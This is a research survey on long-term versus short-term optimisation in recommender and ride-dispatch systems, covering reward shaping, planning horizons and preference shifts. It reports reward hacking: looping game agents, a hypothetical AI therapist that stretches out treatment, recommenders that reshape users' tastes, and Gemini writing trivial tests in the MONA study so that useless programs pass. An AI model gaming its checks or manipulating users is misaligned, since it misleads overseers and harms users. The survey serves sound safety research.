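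This is strong evidence that most early results are usable, but less reassuring for the cases in this report. The participants named content quality and aggressive monetisation in games among the exceptions, and in both a company can gain now by giving users something worse. An average over all product changes says little about a change that was chosen because it raises immediate revenue. Two months may also be too short, as several of the review's examples suggest:

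- Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After one month the group was more active by most measures. After two years it was less active.
- When Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first, but more than the comparison group after a year.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, then recovered, and was higher than in the comparison group after three months.
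- At Pandora, the effect of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The workshop participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the early value of the long-run measure itself. To predict the effect on daily users in six months, for example, a company would use the effect on daily users this week. The participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the right decision, which helps explain the apparent conflict with the job-training study, where the average effect so far was nearly double the true one but had the right sign throughout. A company that has to weigh a gain in revenue against a loss of users needs to know the size of each effect as well as its sign.

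The simple surrogate works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, because few people book during a short test. It is also unreliable for revenue when more revenue now means less engagement. More elaborate indices might do better, but participants distrusted indices they could not explain to the managers who use them. Such indices can also look more certain than they are, because their margins of error account for sampling noise but not for the possibility that the surrogacy assumption is false.

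Participants agreed that a surrogate can't be validated without at least a few long experiments. One option is a holdout, in which a small random group keeps the old version for months after everyone else has switched. A holdout takes engineering time and denies the group a version that the company believes is better. It can also become hard to interpret, because the company keeps changing the product and the final difference reflects all of those changes combined.

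The experiments that last long enough are not a random sample either, because companies usually stop a test early when the results are plainly bad. They therefore have more evidence about how good early results develop than about how bad ones do. Short tests also overrepresent highly active users, because occasional users may not visit during the test. At LinkedIn, less active members showed the largest learned response to ads, so short tests could miss much of the harm.

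### Which signals predicted return at Pinterest

Pinterest, a website where people collect images called Pins, has published two studies of early signals. In the more recent one, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. The researchers looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded a lasting increase in activity, defined as at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people reached that level.

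A raw count of actions depends heavily on how many Pins someone sees. If a person usually sees 100 Pins and clicks on 5, then one day sees 400 and clicks on 12, their clicks have more than doubled but their click rate has fallen from 5% to 3%. The researchers therefore divided each count by impressions (Pins shown) and subtracted the person's median rate over the previous two weeks. Several signals changed sign as a result.

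| Behaviour | Ranked against the person's own past | After controlling for impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Light engagement with many topics | Positive | Negative |
| Using many parts of the site | Positive | Negative |
| Saving Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Exploring from one Pin to related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Deep engagement with many topics | Positive | Positive |

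Wang and colleagues conclude that clicks and light engagement mostly reflected broad, shallow browsing. Rewarding a recommender for clicks could therefore encourage behaviour associated with a lower chance of becoming a regular user, among people who see the same number of Pins. But these are correlations across users, and a person who saves many Pins may already have had a reason to return. The team used the correlations to choose candidates for experiments, which is safer than treating them as causal effects.

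One candidate, leaving a Pin within a second of opening it, shows why the experiments were necessary. Such a quick exit probably meant the recommendation was poor, so Pinterest trained its home feed to avoid Pins likely to cause one. Overall home feed results improved at first, but longer measurement showed falling retention and engagement among less active users, which an average over all users would have hidden. The team found that these users often went on to do something useful after a shorter look, so it cut the threshold to half a second. In a month-long test of the new version, sessions with a meaningful action rose by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%, and the trends in active users were positive for both groups.

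The earlier study, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025), used only one signal, which was whether people return to a Pin they have saved. This signal makes it easier to connect a later visit to a particular recommendation. If someone saves a picture of shoes on Monday and opens it from their own collection on Saturday, the team can credit that visit to the recommendation of the shoes and not to everything else the person saw that week. Most such returns happen within a few days, so the team counted them for only a week after the save. It trained the recommender to predict which Pins people would save and revisit, and ranked those Pins higher.

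Pinterest tested this from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Return visits to saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18% per user, and the number of active users rose by 0.1%. The rise in active users was significant at the 5% level but would have been very hard to detect in a much smaller test.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the new recommender increased activity over two months. It is weaker evidence that revisiting caused the increase, because people also saved 0.94% more Pins and the new version had more data about each Pin's popularity. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people who revisit soon may be more active afterwards simply because active people come back sooner. Neither study followed users long enough to show whether the gains last beyond the test.

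The signal also changed what people were shown. Saves rose most on topics such as beauty and architecture, where people often return to a Pin, and fell on some topics where they rarely do, such as finance and health. Someone who saves health advice may need to read it only once, in which case a recommender that ranks by revisits would undervalue it, and a small rise in active users would not reveal the loss.

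A platform could instead ask people directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-question survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that asks viewers whether they are satisfied with the current video. The survey appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the viewers who see it respond, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers. It comes closer to measuring satisfaction than watch time does, but it is just as short-term, because people answer while the video is still playing.

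## Can the reward be changed so that a short-sighted optimiser chooses well?

A short-sighted optimiser can choose well if each reward includes a good enough estimate of how the action changes continuation value. Simpler additions, such as a bonus for ending a trip in a good location, can leave the driver worse off than ranking trips by fare.

Suppose a designer tries to repair the two-zone example by adding $10 to the dispatcher's score for every drop-off in the centre. The driver doesn't receive this money. Some passengers in the centre also want very short rides, which pay $3, take 5 minutes and end in the centre.

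| Driver always takes | Score per hour with the bonus | Real earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The $3 central trip | $78.00 | $18.00 |
| The $12 central trip | $52.80 | $28.80 |
| The suburban trip and the return | $27.50 | $22.50 |

The bonus makes the suburban trip unattractive, as the designer intended. But an optimiser that maximises its score per hour now picks the $3 trip, because it can then collect the bonus every 10 minutes instead of every 25. The driver earns $18 an hour, less than by always going to the suburb.

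A dispatcher that compares only the total score of each trip would rank the $12 trip (which scores $22) above the $3 trip ($13), but it would still choose the suburban trip ($30). A bonus of more than $18 would correct that choice. It would also make the $3 trip even more attractive to any optimiser that takes time into account.

Learning programs have exploited similar bonuses. In a boat-racing game that Marklund and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a program to complete laps quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a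 radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### Rewarding the change in value

The bicycle's reward needed a penalty for riding away that matched the bonus for riding closer. Ng, Harada and Russell described the general form of such a reward in 1999. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When an action leads from $s$ to $s'$, the designer adds

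$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Klassen illustrates this with a simplified bicycle problem in which each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal pays 100. If a step towards the goal earns 3 extra points, one step forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, and repeating them forever beats reaching the goal. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back also loses 3 points. Going forward and back then costs 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

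Without discounting, the added terms always cancel over a cycle, because the optimiser gives up on leaving a state whatever it gained on arriving there. With discounting, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so these terms cancel and only the starting state's potential remains. Since that state is the same for every policy, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

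This guarantee requires that the potential depend only on the state and that the formula use the same discount factor as the long-run objective. Without discounting, the version Klassen presents also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state, which must have a potential of zero and after which there are no more rewards. *Inverse RL*, a set of notes on learning rewards, states that no other kind of added term preserves the best policies in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result from added terms to the full set of transformations that preserve the best policies.

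For the driver, we can set the potential of the centre to zero and that of the suburb to −$21, its relative value from the earlier calculation. The dispatcher's score then includes a $21 charge for arriving in the suburb and a $21 refund for returning. The suburban trip scores $30 − $21 = $9, the longer central trip $12 and the short one $3, so a dispatcher that looks only at the next score makes the right choice. The return trip scores $15 + $21 = $36, which brings the round trip back to $45. The long-run averages are therefore still $28.80, $22.50 and $18 an hour. (This driver works forever without discounting, but the potential left over never exceeds $21 and has no effect on an average over unlimited time.)

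The best potential for a short-sighted optimiser is the continuation value under the best policy, $V^*(s)$. The shaped reward for an action is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

Every action in a state has the same $V^*(s)$ subtracted, so ranking actions by the shaped reward is the same as ranking them by their full long-run value. DiDi's value-adjusted weights have this form but use values estimated under its current dispatcher.

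Errors in the potential do much more harm when the optimiser is short-sighted. An optimiser that maximises the long-run total ranks policies correctly with any potential, because the charge and refund cancel even when both are wrong. A dispatcher that looks only at the next score needs an accurate potential. If the charge for arriving in the suburb were below $18, it would choose the suburban trip again. If the charge were $45, it would turn down a suburban trip that paid $50, although the driver breaks even at $42.60. Shaping therefore still requires an estimate of the future, which becomes part of the reward.

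The $21 charge also leaves out the cost of driving time, so the dispatcher would choose a suburban trip that paid $35, even though that is below the break-even fare. The designer can fix this by making the potential fall by 48 cents a minute during the shift. The $12 trip then scores $2.40, the $3 trip $0.60 and the $35 suburban trip −$5.20. The total time charge over a shift is the same whichever trips the driver takes, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

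A driver who ends a shift in the suburb never gets the refund. With 45 minutes left, the suburban trip was the best choice, but the charge would make its $30 fare look worth only $9. *A timely match for ride-hailing and ride-pooling services* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by adding a closing term to the last reward. This term cancels any remaining potential, so the shaped rewards add up to the same total as the original ones.

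Bao and colleagues use shaping to help a program learn when to stop collecting requests and match them to drivers. Pickup times enter its reward only when it makes a match, so it gets little feedback on whether waiting was worthwhile. They set the potential to the negative of the total pickup time that an immediate match would produce, so the program gets a reward as soon as waiting makes shorter pickups possible. In a simulator built on New York trip records, their method reduced total waiting time by 3.1% for ordinary rides and 20.1% for shared ones. The comparison is between the whole method and other rules for when to match, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of shaping.

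### Treating value as reward

The centre bonus adds the centre's value to the dispatcher's reward at every drop-off there but never subtracts it for departures. Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error conflating reward with value. They prove that even a slight conflation can lead an optimiser to the worst possible policy.

Their example, mentioned earlier in the discussion of average reward, has three states. The designer wants the *terminal goal* for its own sake and the *instrumental goal* only as a means of reaching it.

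| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the instrumental goal, which succeeds with probability $\epsilon$ |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | $M$ | Return to the common state |

The best policy always moves on, and earns an average of

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

per step. With $M = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 9.79. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1. Yet the instrumental goal has a high continuation value, about 979 more than that of the common state, because the reward of 1000 is only one step away.

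A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ if it is a blend of the two:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad c > 0,\quad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

The constants $c$ and $k$ allow for differences in scale and starting point, which don't affect the choice of policy. The degree of conflation is $\beta$, and at $\beta = 1$ the proxy consists entirely of value.

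In the numerical example, a $\beta$ of 0.012 is enough to cause the failure. If we set the value of the common state to zero, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is about 10.8 per step. The policy that keeps reaching the terminal goal gets an average proxy reward of about 9.9 per step, because it spends most of its time in the common state. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal and receives a true reward of −1 per step.

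The theorem applies to any degree of conflation $\beta$ above zero. If $M is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough for that $\beta$, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1. The proof shows that $\epsilon$ below $\beta/3$ and $M$ above $9/\beta^2$ are sufficient.

If the designer had used the same values as a potential, the agent would have gained 979 points on arriving at the instrumental goal but nothing extra for staying, so staying would have cost it 1 point per step, as it should.

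Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

The $3 trip resembles the second condition. The driver can repeat it every 10 minutes and always ends up in a good location, but earns much less than under the best policy.

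### How learning from preferences can cause the error

Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between short sequences of behaviour. People tend to consider what will happen afterwards, so a designer can conflate reward with value without adding a bonus by hand. This is also why human approval might give a short-sighted system some foresight. But if someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health, an assistant could wrongly infer that they prefer the taste of vegetables.

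In Marklund and colleagues' model, people judge a sequence by its rewards plus the value of its final state, but the standard learning method assumes that they count only the rewards. Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example, this leads to the worst policy whenever $M$ is above $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, which is about 1.01 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01. With longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

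A learned reward might also represent how good an action is compared with the best available one, which is $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. This is the ideal shaped reward described earlier, so in principle it preserves the best policy. But Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues found poor results in 2024 when the learned reward only approximated this quantity. A likely reason is that errors in the approximation need not cancel over a cycle, as errors in a potential always do.

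Experiments with arcade games provide some evidence of conflation. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a program trained on a learned reward to play *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder to reach a key. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely, apparently because the learned reward was high there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, so the program could collect the reward for being near the key far more often than the reward for succeeding.

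Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist might start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually extend the time. If its reward includes the value of these early steps, it could keep asking for short periods of resistance, since a cured patient would stop coming. The company would probably notice and correct this behaviour, but the therapist might then exploit another intermediate step.

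The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. So the theorem proves that a small error can have the worst possible effect, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

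### Spotify's podcast recommendations

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a system deployed at Spotify that adds estimated future value to an immediate result. Spotify had been recommending the podcasts that people were most likely to try, which were often not the ones they would keep listening to.

For shows that a person has never played, the new system ranks each recommendation by

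$$\text{probability of listening} \times (1 + \text{stickiness}).$$

The 1 counts the first day of listening, and stickiness is the predicted number of later days on which the person will return to the show within about 60 days. Suppose one show has a 10% chance of a first listen and a stickiness of 2, while another has a 6% chance and a stickiness of 9. The first scores 0.3 and the second 0.6, so the system recommends the show that fewer people will try. (These figures are invented.)

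This score simplifies a formula that counts only the change a recommendation causes. The full formula subtracts the chance that the person would have listened anyway, and the future listening that would have followed without a listen today. Both are small for an unfamiliar show, but they matter for a show that someone already plays every morning, because most of the listening that follows a recommendation would have happened without it. Maystre and colleagues applied the full formula to familiar shows using past data but had not tested it on users.

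Spotify ran two live tests on new shows. In the first, each user received one recommendation in a banner at the top of the app, chosen from 3 to 74 shows depending on the country. For 63% of users, the tested policies did not all pick the same show. Among these users, fewer tried the show recommended by the long-term system, but over 60 days they spent 81% more minutes on it and listened to it on 32% more days.

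The second test changed the ranking of a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. By the eighth week, people shown the long-term ranking spent 1.7% more time on podcasts overall. The number of people who found at least one show they kept listening to rose by 5.4%. The 1.7% better reflects the benefit to Spotify than the 81%, which covers a single recommended show. The gain took weeks to build, so a short test would have understated it.

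These tests are good evidence that adding future value can improve a deployed recommender, because they used random groups and measured later behaviour directly. However, the reported measures cover only podcasts, so some of the extra listening may have replaced music. The model also assumes that people leave Spotify at a fixed rate whatever it recommends, much as DiDi's model assumed a fixed set of drivers. The Spotify model therefore can't represent a recommendation that annoys someone enough to make them cancel.

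Limiting the prediction to the recommended show made the system practical. Maystre and colleagues found that estimating a recommendation's effect from a person's total podcast listening over 60 days would have needed more than 120,000 times as much data to detect the same difference. The narrower measure depends on the assumption that recommending one show doesn't affect listening to others. They acknowledge that such effects probably exist, but the rise in total podcast listening suggests that these effects did not cancel the benefit.

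A newly released show has no 60-day history from which to estimate stickiness. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by updating a prediction of each show's long-term value as daily listening data arrive. The prediction method is trained on complete histories of older shows and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The recommender then chooses shows by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each show from the current estimates and picks the highest. Shows with uncertain prospects therefore still get some recommendations.

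Zhang and colleagues report large benefits in an A/B test and say that Spotify now uses the idea as a core part of its recommender. In their theory, the guaranteed performance is better when early listening reveals more about the final outcome, which they quantify. The method would help much less with shows where the people who will stay and the people who will leave listen in the same way early on.

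### Limits as an alternative to added rewards

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and forbid some choices. Suppose the dispatcher may not send a driver anywhere with an expected wait of more than 20 minutes. This excludes the suburb, where the wait is 50 minutes, so the dispatcher chooses the $12 central trip, which has the highest remaining fare. The designer still has to estimate the wait but doesn't have to convert it into dollars.

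However, the cap also blocks a suburban trip whose fare makes up for the wait. If the fare were $60, the driver would end up $17.40 better off than with the central trip. Potential-based shaping with a time charge would allow the suburban trip.

A limit on average idle time is more flexible, but a greedy dispatcher may use all of it. Suppose the driver may spend at most 30% of a shift waiting, and the dispatcher chooses the suburban trip whenever the limit allows. It can then assign one suburban round trip for every eight $12 trips, and the driver earns $26.44 an hour. That is more than the $22.50 from always going to the suburb but less than $28.80, because the dispatcher's reward still favours the suburban trip.

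The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the score for each idle minute, which would affect every choice. Suppose another central trip pays $25 for an hour's driving. Including the usual 5-minute wait, it earns the driver $23.08 an hour, compared with $28.80 for the $12 trip. If the penalty is more than about 78 cents a minute, even an optimiser that maximises its long-run score will choose the $25 trip, because it involves less waiting per hour. Under the 30% limit, an optimiser that maximises long-run earnings would still choose the $12 trip, because both trips are within the limit and the limit has no effect until the optimiser reaches it.

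Limits are therefore most useful for harm that is hard to price. A platform could require the dispatcher to serve any passenger whose request has already failed twice, without calculating what it loses if that person gives up. Researchers have studied such limits for shared rides, and Bao and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of carpooling with explicit limits on waiting and detours. The platform also needs a rule for when no option meets the limit. Late at night, for example, every destination might have an expected wait of more than 20 minutes, and the dispatcher would have to choose the shortest wait or leave the passenger without a ride.

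## Is a longer horizon always better?

A shorter horizon can produce a better policy because, in practice, an optimiser predicts the future from limited data. An optimiser that looks far ahead can also find ways to raise its reward that its owner would not want, such as changing what users like or tampering with its own tests. If its predictions were accurate and its reward measured exactly what its owner wanted, planning over the full horizon would never do worse than planning over a shorter one.

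### The case for looking further ahead

A long horizon removes the stranded-driver error. In the two-zone example, an optimiser that maximises earnings over a whole shift needs no bonus for the centre or charge for the suburb, because the 50-minute wait already lowers the total. It also takes the suburban trip when only 45 minutes of the shift are left, without a special rule. The designer doesn't have to find an early measurement that predicts the outcome, or a bonus that the optimiser can't exploit.

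Looking ahead can also reveal good strategies that no person would have suggested. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. A program trained to make moves that experts approve of would probably not have found it.

However, the horizon has to be long enough, and extending it slightly can make things worse. Suppose a dispatcher maximises the fares a driver will collect within a fixed time, counting each fare at drop-off, and replans at every new choice.

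| Horizon | Best plan within it | Resulting earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | One central trip ($12) | $28.80 |
| 60 minutes | The suburban trip ($30), which beats two central trips ($24) | $22.50 |
| 90 minutes | Two central trips, then the suburban trip ($54) | $28.80 |

The 30-minute dispatcher makes the right choice by luck, because the suburban fare arrives after 40 minutes, outside its horizon. With a 60-minute horizon, it counts that fare but not the cost of the return trip. Farquhar and colleagues construct a similar problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead loses 91.

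Once the horizon reaches 65 minutes, the dispatcher in this example always starts with a central trip, so a longer horizon brings no further benefit. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) calls this the *effective planning horizon*, the length beyond which more information about the future does not increase profit. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies features of a problem's rewards and transitions that limit the loss from planning over less than the full horizon. Both results assume that the planner has an accurate model.

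### Why limited data can favour a shorter horizon

When a model is inaccurate, planning over the true horizon can produce a worse policy than planning over a shorter one. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves a result of this kind for models estimated from data. The paper's explanation resembles the standard one for overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data.

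Let $J(\pi)$ be the true long-run return of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy. Planning with a smaller discount factor $\gamma$ would give $\pi_\gamma$ if the model were exact, but gives $\hat\pi_\gamma$ with the estimated model. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_\gamma) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\gamma)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_\gamma) - J(\hat\pi_\gamma)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

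The bias comes from ignoring real consequences. If every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the true discount factor is $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, the bias is at most

$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The estimation error tends to move the other way. At $\gamma = 0$, a planner that knows the fares will pick the same policy whatever its model predicts about later demand. As $\gamma$ rises, more of the decision depends on the model, and errors in the model can make more policies look best.

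An invented example shows the same trade-off in a single estimate. A platform wants to estimate how much more drivers earn after a drop-off in one district than in another, so it averages the recorded earnings after drop-offs in each. The true difference is $12 over the day, of which $7 appears in the first hour and $11 within two hours. Each driver's hourly earnings vary randomly with a standard deviation of $15, independently of other hours.

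| Hours counted | Bias | Typical error, 50 drop-offs per district | Typical error, 5,000 drop-offs per district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $5.83 | $5.01 |
| 2 | $1 | $4.36 | $1.09 |
| 8 | $0 | $8.49 | $0.85 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. With 50 drop-offs, counting two hours is best because the remaining six hours add much more noise than information. The platform should count all eight hours when it has 5,000 drop-offs.

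Later work also suggests that the best horizon depends on the data. *POMRL* (2022) found that planning with more samples reduced the loss and raised the best discount factor. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied learning from a fixed set of past records, and derived a bound that favours a lower discount factor when the records are few or cover the possible choices poorly. Even a large set of dispatch records covers the choices poorly if the previous dispatcher rarely sent anyone to certain areas.

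DiDi uses temporal-difference learning. For several methods based on it, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a *regularisation* term, which penalises extreme estimates. A team could therefore keep the true discount factor and add this penalty directly. In their experiments, how well this worked depended strongly on the amount of data, its distribution and how quickly the system moved between states.

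Prediction errors can also build up within one plan. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner that uses a learned model to predict the results of possible action sequences, carries out the start of the best one and then plans again from a new observation. The experiment changed only the planning horizon. Longer horizons were not always better, because errors compounded with each step and planning took longer. A dispatcher that plans again after each drop-off likewise gains less from a detailed prediction of the whole day.

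The statistical argument for a shorter horizon doesn't justify ranking by fare, because DiDi has millions of trips from which to estimate what happens over the next few hours. The argument is stronger for retention, where each driver provides one noisy outcome after several months.

A result that takes months to arrive may also be out of date, because the market may have changed in the meantime. Suppose the value of working in a district drifts at random, with independent weekly changes that have a standard deviation of $1. An estimate that is one day old will typically be wrong by about $0.38, and one that is 26 weeks old by about $5.10. Recording more drivers does not reduce this error. Temporal-difference learning avoids much of the delay by updating after every trip, but it can only account for consequences that its states represent, and they do not include a driver's growing wish to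 quit.

### Incentives to change the users

An optimiser causes some of the changes in its data, while others would happen whatever it did. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, illustrate the difference with a program that predicts car crashes. If the program learned from summer data, snow is a change it did not cause. If its warnings make drivers brake, it has changed the data, which in this case is its purpose.

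A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its readers, or by changing who reads and what they like until clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second *auto-induced distributional shift*. There is an incentive to cause this shift whenever it would raise the score, but the learning method may hide that incentive. For example, a recommender trained only on the next click gets no credit for making later clicks more predictable.

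One test of whether a myopic learner ignores such incentives is a small game in which it chooses to cooperate or defect at each step, playing against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but reduces the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should therefore defect, and the basic version almost always did.

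The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, a common method that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often cooperated, even though each still had a discount factor of 0. Selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had left them better off, which restored the long-run incentive that the discount factor was supposed to remove.

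Even a single learner could fail the test. Q-learning, a simple method, keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Because this learner usually repeated its last move, it often cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards are higher. That can keep its estimates for the two actions almost equal. In three of the five runs shown, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

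Companies also select among trained systems. A company that trains a recommender on the next click, but keeps the version with the best retention after three months, is adding a long-run objective from outside the training process. The effect should be weaker than in the experiment because a company compares far fewer versions. Still, a discount factor of 0 does not by itself make the whole process myopic.

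Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This worked well in the game, apart from some cooperation in small populations, but not in their simulated news recommender. In that simulation, showing an article increased interest in similar ones, and readers with little interest in it became less likely to return. Population-based training improved the recommender's predictions faster but also changed the readership faster and more. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, it caused more change for the same accuracy. The researchers built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows how training can exploit them but not how large they are among real readers.

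### What a long-horizon recommender did to simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with one that maximised engagement over time. The simulated users' preferences moved gradually towards what they expected to see. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Maximising engagement over time therefore favoured moving all users towards those preferences.

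The researchers could not tell from engagement alone whether this was bad for users, because a recommender scores well on engagement even if it has completely replaced their tastes. So they also scored the same choices against the preferences users started with and against those they would have developed with random recommendations, which the paper calls natural shifts. They also trained some recommenders to maximise all three scores together, which penalises them for moving users away from either set of preferences.

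| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

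The penalised long-horizon recommender had the highest sum, partly because it was trained to maximise that sum. But it also beat the myopic recommender trained on the same sum. If the reward includes the harm, a long horizon can help an optimiser avoid that harm.

A real platform can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. When they used this model in place of the simulated users, training with the penalty still produced a much better recommender, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. The model's estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than twice the true score.

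The choice of standard is harder to defend, because random recommendations are only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender, and the penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome, such as acquiring a taste for jazz. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that not every real system rewards it. They wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice.

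The live experiments described earlier don't fill this gap. Google's work on ads shows that a deployed system can change how users respond to it, but that change reduced Google's revenue, so Google had a reason to prevent it. Spotify's long-term system increased podcast listening over 60 days, but listening would rise whether the system found shows people already wanted or changed what they wanted.

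### MONA: short optimisation with an overseer's foresight

A longer horizon also gives an optimiser more opportunity to interfere with how its owner judges it. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term *multi-step reward hacking* for an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps working together. Such strategies are hard to catch because each step may look harmless and an early step can weaken the check on a later one.

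Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

where the continuation value $V(s')$ comes from the rewards that actually follow. MONA instead maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must not base this forecast on the action's observed effects. If an action helps later for a reason the overseer did not foresee, training does not reward the system for that benefit.

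Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval $r^A$ equals the expected continuation value under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original rewards. A one-step dispatcher with accurate potentials chooses well by the same calculation. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval reflects an expert's policy, MONA's policy is at least as good as the expert's.

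In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, then a program to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was mainly the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to show much improvement.

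Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. In ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests that had made that reward easy to earn, whereas in MONA the reward for each step affected only that step.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system was cheating consistently. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it wrote programs that always returned one fixed value. The MONA system sorted the list. The ordinary system got a higher measured reward, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that neither system had written.

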